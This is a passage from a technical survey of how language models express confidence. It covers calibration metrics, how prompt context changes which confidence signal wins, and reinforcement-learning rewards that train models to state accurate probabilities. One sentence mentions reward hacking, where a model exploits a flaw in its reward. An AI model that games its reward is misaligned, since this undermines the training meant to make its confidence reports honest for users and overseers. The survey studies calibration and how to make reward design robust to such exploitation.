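Results are less favorable on questions that models can rarely answer. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning and with models that also received reinforcement learning. The table includes results from AIME, a difficult math competition, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The last column counts the questions each model declined to answer on SimpleQA and FreshQA, a second factual set.

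| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.615 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B (fine-tuned) | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 | 0.611 | 76 |
| Skywork 32B (with reinforcement learning) | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.624 | 0.615 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 0.515 | 0.695 | 480 |
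| DeepSeek-R1 (with reinforcement learning) | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 0.324 | 0.705 | 81 |

On AIME, much of the reduction in ECE comes from higher accuracy. Assuming the models were overconfident at every confidence level, mean confidence was about 0.85 for Qwen2.5 and 0.90 for R1-Distill-Qwen. The fine-tuned model was therefore no less confident, but its accuracy was closer to its confidence. Skywork is a more convincing case of better calibration, because it was less accurate than R1-Distill-Qwen and its mean confidence was only about 0.70. The higher AUROCs also show that confidence became better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

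On SimpleQA, fine-tuning on reasoning worsened the 32B model's ECE and left AUROC almost unchanged. The same comparison, between Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen, had shown a clear improvement in Yoon and colleagues' tests on easier factual questions. Reasoning may help a model detect uncertainty between two candidate answers it has information about, but do little when it has no relevant information.

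Refusals also affect the comparison, because Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE on the factual sets using only the questions a model attempted. Qwen2.5 declined thousands of questions, probably including many it would have got wrong, while the reasoning models attempted nearly all. On the questions both kinds of model answered, the smaller reasoning models were not notably more accurate. They therefore lost a useful way to express uncertainty that a confidence score does not capture. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, also declined less often than DeepSeek-V3 but was better calibrated on both factual sets.

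### Reasoning compared with repeated sampling

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how long a single model, R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, reasoned about 270 open-ended questions on facts and math. They stopped the reasoning at a fixed length or appended "Wait" to make it continue. They compared the model's stated confidence with semantic entropy from ten short answers, which used about as many tokens as a moderate amount of reasoning.

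| Signal | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, facts | AUROC, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 218 | 37% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

With the same compute, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, while reasoning produced more right answers. Stated confidence nearly matched semantic entropy when the reasoning was longer, after about 200 tokens on factual questions and 3,500 on math. Longer reasoning did not improve accuracy on the factual questions, so the better separation there did not come from more correct answers.

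Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no confidence it can report directly and must first write out possible answers. To support this, they gave the reasoning to GPT-4o mini and asked it to predict the original model's answer. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o mini's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.841, close to the 0.851 of the original model's stated confidence. But the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so GPT-4o mini was not simply recovering the stated confidence. Miao and Ungar and Kumaran and colleagues also describe probes that found information about correctness or confidence in other models' activations before those models had written any reasoning. A model may have such information and fail to use it when it states a number.

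Reasoning benefits stated confidence, but the final answer's token probabilities usually move towards 1 once the reasoning has named a conclusion. A stated number can still reflect doubts expressed earlier in the text. Some token scores can nevertheless outperform stated confidence. When Tao and colleagues tested eight Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, the token score averaged over the response had a higher AUROC than the stated number in six of them, including 0.791 against 0.733 for the 32B model.

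### Results for frontier models

Leading models of early 2025 with similar accuracy differed in how well calibrated their stated confidence was. On MMLU-Pro, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.025 for Qwen3 235B in reasoning mode, 0.055 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.081 for Grok 3, 0.119 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.176 for GPT-4.1. Their accuracies ranged from 77% to 88%.

There is less evidence on newer models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still overconfident in Dai and Wang's tests, and Claude Sonnet 5's good ranking in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test is based on very few errors. These results don't show whether the same models' token probabilities would have done better. All three models now have successors.

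### Which signal won in each study

The table covers comparisons of stated confidence with another signal from the same model. It omits the studies by Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues because they compared stated confidence across different models.

| Study | Models | Rival to stated confidence | Better calibration | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Five chat models from 2023 | Sampling frequency, ten answers | Stated, in 14 of 15 comparisons with four guesses | About even, on a measure that also depends on accuracy |
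| Ni and colleagues | Four chat models, 2023 generation | Average logprob of the answer | Token, on alignment with a fitted threshold | Token, generally |
| Tao and colleagues | 13 closed models, 2024–2025 | Geometric mean over the response | Token, in 10 of 13 | Stated number, in 11 of 13 |
| Tao and colleagues | Seven sizes of Qwen3, ordinary mode | Sampling frequency, ten responses | Sampling, in all seven | Sampling, in all seven |
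| Müller and colleagues | 12 open chat and reasoning models | Product of adjusted token confidences | Neither; sampling frequency beat both | Not a criterion in the study |
| Podolak and Verma | One distilled reasoning model | Semantic entropy, ten answers | Not compared | Semantic entropy, at equal cost |

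## How the measurement protocol changes which signal wins

Published comparisons of stated and token confidence use different models, questions and prompts, so it is hard to tell why their results conflict. Kim and Kang removed most of these differences in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. In their main test, they kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label the same, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities.

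The study tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Ministral 3, and Qwen3.5 with its reasoning turned off. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU in a few words, without seeing any answer options. Pairing each model with each dataset gives 20 settings, with 734 to 1,155 answers in each. A prompt from Tian and colleagues had each model state, in a single response, its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct.

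### One answer in three contexts

Token confidence here is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. To compute it, a program gives the model some text followed by the answer and reads the probability of each answer token. The preceding text can be anything, even a prompt that would not have led the model to write that answer. The table shows the three scoring contexts, using "Thomas Jefferson" as the answer.

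| Context | User's message | Start of the reply, before "Thomas Jefferson" | Mean token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "Question: Who was the third US president? Answer:" | Nothing | 0.149 |
| Label in the reply | "Question: Who was the third US president?" | "Answer:" | 0.185 |
| Original prompt | The request for a guess and a probability, then the question | "Guess:" | 0.732 |

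The same answers therefore looked very doubtful in one context and fairly certain in another. The next table averages the results over the 20 settings.

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence, label in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token confidence, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

With the bare question, the average absolute difference in ECE between the two signals was 0.304. Switching to the original prompt shifted this gap by 0.287, nearly as much as the gap itself. For AUROC, the shift was 0.189, larger than the original gap of 0.145. The 95% interval for the shift excluded zero in 19 of the 20 settings for ECE and in 17 for AUROC.

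Under each metric, the better signal changed between the two contexts in eight settings where the intervals supported a winner in both. Under AUROC, it also changed in five other settings, but the intervals there did not support a winner in both contexts.

The original prompt improved the AUROC of token confidence in all 20 settings. The new context must therefore have changed the ranking of the answers, and not only the scale of the scores.

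### Why ECE and AUROC can favor different signals

Token confidence averaged 0.149 with the bare question and 0.732 with the original prompt, but its average ECE was almost the same with both. The error changed direction, from mean confidence below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings with the bare question to mean confidence above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt.

Which error is larger depends on how hard the questions are. The models' stated confidence averaged about 0.86. The table shows how far that figure and the two token averages are from accuracy on an easy and a hard set of questions.

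| Accuracy | Stated confidence of 0.86 | Token confidence of 0.15 (bare question) | Token confidence of 0.73 (original prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

On the easy set, stated confidence beats token confidence from the bare question but loses to token confidence from the original prompt. On the hard set, token confidence wins in both contexts. The experiment showed a similar pattern. Token confidence was better calibrated with the original prompt than with the bare question in eight of the ten settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of the settings where it was below 50%.

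This also explains why ECE and AUROC can disagree. With the bare question, token confidence had a lower average ECE than stated confidence but a much lower AUROC. A score that stays near 0.15 can have a low ECE on hard questions because it is close to the accuracy, even if it ranks answers little better than chance.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, also found that which signal is better calibrated depends on the task. They tested five open chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, where the models were right only 16% to 29% of the time, token confidence was better calibrated for every model, with an ECE of 0.09 to 0.50, compared with 0.61 to 0.78 for stated confidence. On four easier benchmarks, the difference was usually near zero or favored stated confidence.

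### Why the instruction matters more than the answer's position

A question alone doesn't specify how a chat model should phrase its reply, so much of the probability may go to wordings other than the short answer "Thomas Jefferson", such as "The third US president was Thomas Jefferson". Instructing the model to give only a short answer removes most of this uncertainty about wording.

Kim and Kang's results fit this explanation, though they did not test it directly. They added the parts of the original prompt one at a time and scored the same answers after either "Answer:" or "Guess:".

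| User's message | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean confidence after "Answer:" | Mean confidence after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Original prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Original prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

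The short-guess instruction had by far the largest effect. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the reply lowered AUROC only from 0.568 to 0.549. Asking for a probability raised mean token confidence after "Guess:" but barely changed AUROC there.

A study therefore needs to specify the prompt behind its token baseline in more detail than saying it had no confidence request. The plain question and the short-guess instruction both fit that description, yet switching between them changed the winner, with support from the intervals, in four settings under ECE and three under AUROC. Switching between the short-guess instruction and the original prompt moved the gap by only 0.113 for ECE and 0.050 for AUROC, and the intervals supported no change of winner.

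Token confidence also depends on which prompt produced the answer. The models chose the most likely token at each step, which favors answers that are probable in that particular context. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers to the same questions using the short-guess instruction. The two sets had nearly the same mean token confidence when scored with the bare question, but the original answers' mean was 0.187 higher when both sets were scored in the original prompt. For the second set, token confidence had its highest AUROC, 0.775, in the short-guess prompt, compared with 0.730 in the original prompt and 0.573 with the bare question.

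### Small changes of wording

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues found much smaller effects from rewording in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026). They gave 11 models ten wordings of a question-answering instruction and kept the answers that matched the first wording's answer in meaning. Their robustness measure is one minus the standard deviation of confidence across wordings, averaged over questions. On four datasets, it was 0.94 to 0.95 for token confidence and 0.98 to 0.99 for stated confidence.

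The two studies are compatible, because all ten versions in Xia and colleagues' study asked for a short answer, which left out the change that mattered most in Kim and Kang's study. The high robustness of stated confidence is also limited evidence of its usefulness, since a model that always stated 95% confidence would score a perfect 1. Robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913 when Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence instead of the request for an answer.

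Some individual cases are much more extreme than these averages. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers to all ten versions of a question about the element with the symbol Ti. It stated a confidence of 1.00 after five of those answers and 0.00 after the other five.

Wording can also change ECE by changing accuracy. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the task instruction away from the sentence a model had to classify, accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points on two datasets. If the model's confidence had stayed the same, its ECE would have been very different.

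### Base models and larger models

The effect was weaker in the base versions of the five models. The gap shifted by 0.140 for ECE and 0.137 for AUROC, and the intervals excluded zero in only 11 and 12 settings, respectively. The direction was also no longer consistent, since the original prompt improved the AUROC of token confidence in 9 of the 20 settings. A base model may need the instruction less if it continues "Question" and "Answer" as a familiar pattern in which a short answer comes next. The comparison with chat models is rough, however, because base models often did not follow the requested format. Kim and Kang could use only 12% of the responses from one base model and 16% from another.

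The effect did not weaken with model size. In chat models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the average shift per model ranged from 0.306 to 0.359 for ECE and from 0.202 to 0.295 for AUROC. The intervals excluded zero in all 16 settings.

These results come only from open models that gave short English answers without reasoning first. Reasoning would add hundreds of tokens to the scoring context, often including the answer itself, so the shifts may differ in size for reasoning models.

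### Grading, combining probabilities and answer options

The correctness rule can matter almost as much as the context. By default, Kim and Kang counted an answer as correct if it matched an accepted answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, or if one contained the other. They also tried requiring an exact match, leaving out TruthfulQA because almost no answers there would have passed. Average accuracy fell from 49.3% to 38.7%.

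When the prompt contained only the question, stricter grading moved the ECE gap between the two signals by 0.181, always in favor of token confidence. Token confidence was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence above it, so the drop in accuracy brought it closer to token confidence and further from stated confidence. With the original prompt, both signals were already above accuracy, so their errors grew by similar amounts and the gap moved by only 0.005.

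Other choices made less difference. Using the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean moved the ECE gap by 0.054 to 0.060, depending on the context. Changing the method of estimating ECE moved the gap by at most 0.027 on average.

Some studies make a more basic mistake and score the reference answer instead of the model's own, even though a deployed system has no reference answer to score. With the original prompt, this raised the average AUROC of token confidence from 0.757 to 0.783. A model that answers wrongly usually gives the correct answer a low probability, so scoring the correct answer helps reveal the error.

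Context had less effect when the models chose from lettered options. On SciQ and MMLU, the ECE gap shifted by no more than 0.057 for four of the five models, but by 0.343 and 0.148 for Qwen3.5. The AUROC winner never changed. However, the bare question in this format already included an instruction to reply with one letter, so the test left out the largest change in the instruction.

The calibration of letter probabilities also depends on how they are measured. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that ECE differed by 0.149 on average depending on whether they divided by the total probability of the valid labels. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured letter probabilities on MMLU with and without the chat template, the standard text that marks whose turn it is. Switching from the base models to six chat models without the template raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and adding the template raised it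 by another 0.027. For Llama 3.1 8B, though, the template mattered about as much as the training, with ECE rising from 0.066 for the base model to 0.118 for the chat model without the template and 0.167 with it.

### Stated confidence in supplied answers

In a separate test, Kim and Kang filled in the answer after "Guess:" themselves and let the model write only the probability. They used either the dataset's reference answer or a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question.

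The correct answer received on average only 0.056 more confidence than the wrong answer. It received more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. The small difference is less surprising because the questions were hard for these models. A question was included only if another model had got it wrong, and the models being tested had answered only 23.6% of the questions correctly. They could still reject an absurd answer, giving the reference answer to an unrelated question an average confidence of 0.183.

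The form of a correct answer affected confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists a main form of each answer along with other accepted spellings or names. Replacing the main form with the first alternative lowered confidence by 0.114 on average, and by 0.152 when the two differed. The models themselves also used the main form much more often. Correct answers in the alternative form received 0.019 less confidence than another model's wrong answers.

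On questions they got wrong, the models gave their own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Unlike in the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, every answer here appeared in the model's reply, so the preference may simply mean that a model finds an answer more believable when it would have chosen that answer itself.

Xia and colleagues measured how much each signal changes when the answer to a question changes. They sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. They then compared the average difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups with the average difference within the largest group. The table separates cases where both groups were right or both were wrong from cases where only one was right.

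| Signal | Change when both groups are right or both wrong | Change when only one is right |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| P(True) | 0.231 | 0.347 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.084 | 0.089 |
| P(IK) | 0 | 0 |

Verbalized confidence changed little between different answers to the same question. Token confidence changed more, but it changed almost as much when both answers were right or both were wrong as when only one was right. Of the four signals, only P(True) clearly changed more when one answer was right and the other wrong. P(IK) can't change between answers because it depends only on the question.

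A signal can do well on the usual metrics even if it doesn't depend on the answer given. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose chances of being answered correctly were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score equal to each question's chance, whatever the answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Like P(IK), it would be no help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

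ECE and AUROC don't account for the loss from acting on a wrong answer. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) models a user who either accepts an answer or goes without one. An accepted answer earns 1 point if it is correct and loses $t/(1-t)$ points if it is wrong, where $t$ is the user's risk threshold, and going without an answer earns 0. At $t = 0.9$, one accepted error cancels the points from nine accepted correct answers.

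If an answer is correct with probability $p$, accepting it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. A user who trusts the model's confidence $s$ therefore accepts the answer if $s$ is at least $t$. Averaging the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the score for one answer:

$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if correct} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

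The expected score, $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, is highest when the stated confidence $s$ equals $p$, the true probability that the answer is correct. The score penalizes overconfident errors heavily. A wrong answer scores −1.40 at a confidence of 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99, while a correct answer scores at most 1.

Wu and colleagues applied this score to the stated confidence of 12 models. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had similar accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%) and ECE (0.681 and 0.688), and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama stated a confidence close to 1 for more of its wrong answers.

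Asking Llama for three guesses with probabilities raised its score to −0.25. Isotonic regression on labeled answers raised it to 0.02. A model with Llama's accuracy would also score about 0.02 by giving every answer a confidence of 0.194. Recalibration thus removed the overconfidence that had lowered the score, but the resulting signal was hardly more useful than a constant.

The score also depends on where confidence is capped. A wrong answer with a confidence of 1 would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, which makes the worst possible score −8.21. A cap of 0.99 would make it −3.62. For a model that often outputs 100% confidence, the choice of cap could determine which signal scores better. Wu and colleagues did not score token confidence, so their results don't show which signal supports better decisions.

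Token confidence can be the better signal when false alarms must be rare. *Reasoning's Razor*, a 2025 study of detecting unsafe content and hallucinations, compared the two signals at thresholds where only 1% of harmless cases would trigger an alarm.

*Reasoning's Razor* reports that models using stated confidence caught only 10% of the true cases without reasoning and 15.5% with it. Stated values are too coarse to meet a low limit on false alarms. If 5% of the harmless cases share the highest value, any threshold that catches a true case also flags at least that 5%. Token probabilities rarely tie, so a user can set the threshold much more precisely.

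### What a sound comparison must report

Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published studies that compared stated confidence with another signal, covering 15 methods. Only 11 of the 15 descriptions fully specified the scoring context. Six of those took the probability from a prompt that did not ask for confidence and five from one that did, so the studies measured different things. Nobody has rerun them in a common context to see how many conclusions would change.

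Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that every calibration evaluation should state which confidence signal it tests, and that reviewers should treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method. A comparison of two signals needs to report more detail. Most of the items below come from Kim and Kang's checklist, but the share of readable replies, the division by valid labels and the cap on confidence come from the other studies.

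| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Source of the answer | The full prompt and the method of choosing tokens |
| Scoring context | All the text before the answer, including the chat template, and where the answer starts |
| Scored answer | Confirmation that both signals and the correctness label refer to the model's own answer |
| Token score | How it combines probabilities, and whether it divides by the total for the valid labels |
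| Correctness | The grading rule and the answer format |
| Metrics | ECE and its bins, a ranking metric such as AUROC, and any cap on confidence |
| Readable replies | The share of replies with a usable stated confidence, for each prompt |
| Statistical uncertainty | An interval for the difference between the signals, computed on the same answers |
| Supplied answers | Their source and exact wording, if the model rates answers it did not write |

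The share of replies from which a confidence can be extracted can vary sharply between prompts. With one wording, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a confidence from only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies on a set of film reviews. Averaging over several wordings would have hidden this failure.

No scoring context is neutral, so it should be chosen to match the intended use. A system that decides whether to show its own answer should measure token confidence in the prompt that produced the answer. A system that checks answers from elsewhere needs a threshold set on answers from the same source, because those answers tend to get lower token confidence than the model's own. Calibration corrections don't carry over between contexts. Kim and Kang fitted isotonic regression to scores from the original prompt and applied it to scores from the bare question. The Brier score was 0.124 worse than with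 a correction fitted on the bare question itself. Applying the bare-question correction to scores from the original prompt was 0.149 worse than using one fitted on that prompt.

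## Training models to state accurate probabilities

Unlike rescaling, training can change how a model's stated confidence ranks its answers. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. To their knowledge, it was the first model to state calibrated uncertainty about its own answers.

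### Teaching GPT-3 how often it is right

Lin and colleagues divided 21 types of arithmetic question into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. They had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each sub-task and used its accuracy as the target confidence. If it got 44 right, they labeled all 100 answers "44%", including the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write these labels after its answers, while keeping the answers fixed.

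This kind of target can be wrong for a particular question. Lin and colleagues point out that a correct answer to 10 × 10 may get a low target because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications.

Training used addition and subtraction questions, and testing used two other groups. One group, multiplication and division, was harder for GPT-3 than the training questions. The other contained questions with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and was much easier. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on that group and 21% on the training tasks.

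The table compares stated confidence with the normalized logprob of the answer and with a version of P(True) fine-tuned on whether each answer was correct. The constant is the single confidence value that scored best on the training questions. ECE here uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

| Signal | Many correct answers: Brier | ECE | Multiplication and division: Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
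| Stated confidence, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer logprob, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| P(True), trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best signal for questions with many correct answers. The answer's logprob is at a disadvantage on these questions because the probability is split among the correct answers. On multiplication and division, stated confidence had the highest ECE and did no better than the constant baseline on the Brier score.

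The range of targets in the training data also mattered. When Lin and colleagues trained on multiplication and division instead, few targets were above 50%, and the Brier score on questions with many correct answers rose from 0.220 to 0.363, almost as high as for the untrained logprob. The fine-tuned model seemed to write a number such as "96%" only if that exact number had appeared in training.

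Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but they chose supervised training because it was easier to run through OpenAI's service.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if its expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and the model states $q$. The expected Brier penalty is

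$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only at $q = p$. The table gives the expected penalty for several stated confidences at $p = 0.6$, along with the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which is not a proper scoring rule.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
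| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a model's answers are wrong 40% of the time, it minimizes its average Brier penalty by stating a confidence of 0.6, but it minimizes an absolute-difference penalty by claiming certainty. Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward had the same flaw as the absolute difference.

### Adding a confidence term to the correctness reward

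A Brier penalty on its own would encourage a model to give answers it knows are wrong. An absurd answer with a confidence of 0 has no penalty, while an honest 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract the penalty from the usual reward for correctness. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

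$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

The expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. An honest model sets $q = p$ and receives $p^2$ on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's true probability. At $p = 0.6$, the expected reward is 0.36, compared with 0 for the absurd answer.

Some proper scoring rules can reward a model more for an absurd answer than for a plausible one. The logarithmic score adds $\ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated probability of being correct. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct and the model states 0.6, its expected total reward is −0.07, including a reward of 1 for correctness. An absurd answer with a stated probability of 0 earns more, with a total reward of 0. Damani and colleagues show that bounded scoring rules avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large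 enough.

Damani and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) and applied it to the base model Qwen2.5 7B using GRPO. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

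The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The classifier is a second 7B model trained to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. Token confidence is the mean probability that the correctness-trained model assigned to the tokens of its answer.

| Model and signal | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
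| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token confidence | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Much of the improvement in calibration came from matching average confidence to accuracy. Always stating a confidence of 0.621, the model's accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21.

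The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 and wrote fewer than half as many tokens.

A second version, trained on 15,000 math problems, had an ECE of 0.10 on three math datasets, compared with 0.26 for the model trained with the correctness reward. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7% and 72.9%.

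Later methods vary the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward, but has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. *UCPO* addresses reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its reward, and the overconfidence that uncertainty-based rewards can still produce. It compares confident and uncertain responses separately and adjusts the uncertainty reward as the model changes.

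### Sharpening a signal the model already has

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of $2q - q^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward multiplied out. On factual questions, training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and raised accuracy from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell to 0.166. A model that stated 35.8% confidence in every answer would score 0.230, so the trained model must also have learned to separate right answers from wrong ones.

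A second evaluation compared the method with simpler alternatives on five sets of factual questions. The supervised methods trained the model to write either a target number or one of four confidence labels.

| Method | Exact-match accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| P(True) | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
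| Temperature adapted to each input | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Supervised, number | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Supervised, four labels | 22.4% | 0.204 | 8.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

The last column could be misleading on its own, because a model that is right about a quarter of the time could reach 0% by always stating 0.25. The supervised methods came close to 0% overconfident errors, but they had a much higher ECE than reinforcement learning and lowered accuracy.

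Guo, Gu and colleagues then examined what training had changed inside the model. They converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the confidence digit. In the original model, the last layers favored high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, those layers favored low digits for many of the wrong answers. Training changed the model's output predictions most at the confidence digit and very little in the reasoning.

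They also compared the geometry of the activations before and after training, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the two are identical. The similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer. They conclude that training sharpened an existing confidence signal instead of creating a new one. This fits Miao and Ungar's finding that a model can have information about its accuracy that barely affects the number it states. The similarity is only indirect evidence, though, because a small change in one important direction could leave the overall geometry almost the same.

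A separate experiment trained the model to write the marker "uncertain" while it was still reasoning. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and earned 0 with it. Under these rewards, writing the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of a correct answer is below 4/7, or about 57%. The marker therefore indicates that confidence is below this threshold but does not give a probability. This training changed the later layers much more than training on stated confidence did.

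### A failed attempt to teach success rates

Supervised training needs a target confidence for each answer, and repeated sampling is one way to get it. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The target ranged from 5% if none were correct to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but the method counts correct answers rather than matching ones, so it requires an answer key. The resulting target is closer to the training target for P(IK) than to sampling frequency.

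Cacioli registered the method and the criteria for success in advance. The plan was to keep only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This also removed nearly all the low target confidences. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence on 1,000 new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the model gave near-maximum confidence to 98.4% of its answers. Under the registered criteria, this result meant that the study had failed and should stop.

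Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised AUROC to 0.774. In a control experiment that shuffled the same targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain depended on matching targets to questions. The 0.774 result is exploratory because Cacioli dropped the filter after the earlier failure.

The model had learned to judge answers right or wrong instead of giving graded probabilities. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were correct, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were correct. This gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.18. The training targets explain this pattern, since the model had got either none or all of its ten samples right on 85% of the training questions.

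Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. It also fell to 49.6% in the filtered version, where the most common answer was always correct, so training on wrong answers probably doesn't explain the drop.

### Giving reinforcement learning more numbers to try

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model samples. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved that the expected update for a confidence value is proportional to the probability of sampling it. They also found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses.

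A model that almost always states an inaccurate probability learns more slowly than one that does so half the time. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model can state either 0.95 or 0.3. If it states 0.3 only 1% of the time, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that number's logit is about 0.004. If it states each number half the time, the slope is 0.106, or 25 times as large.

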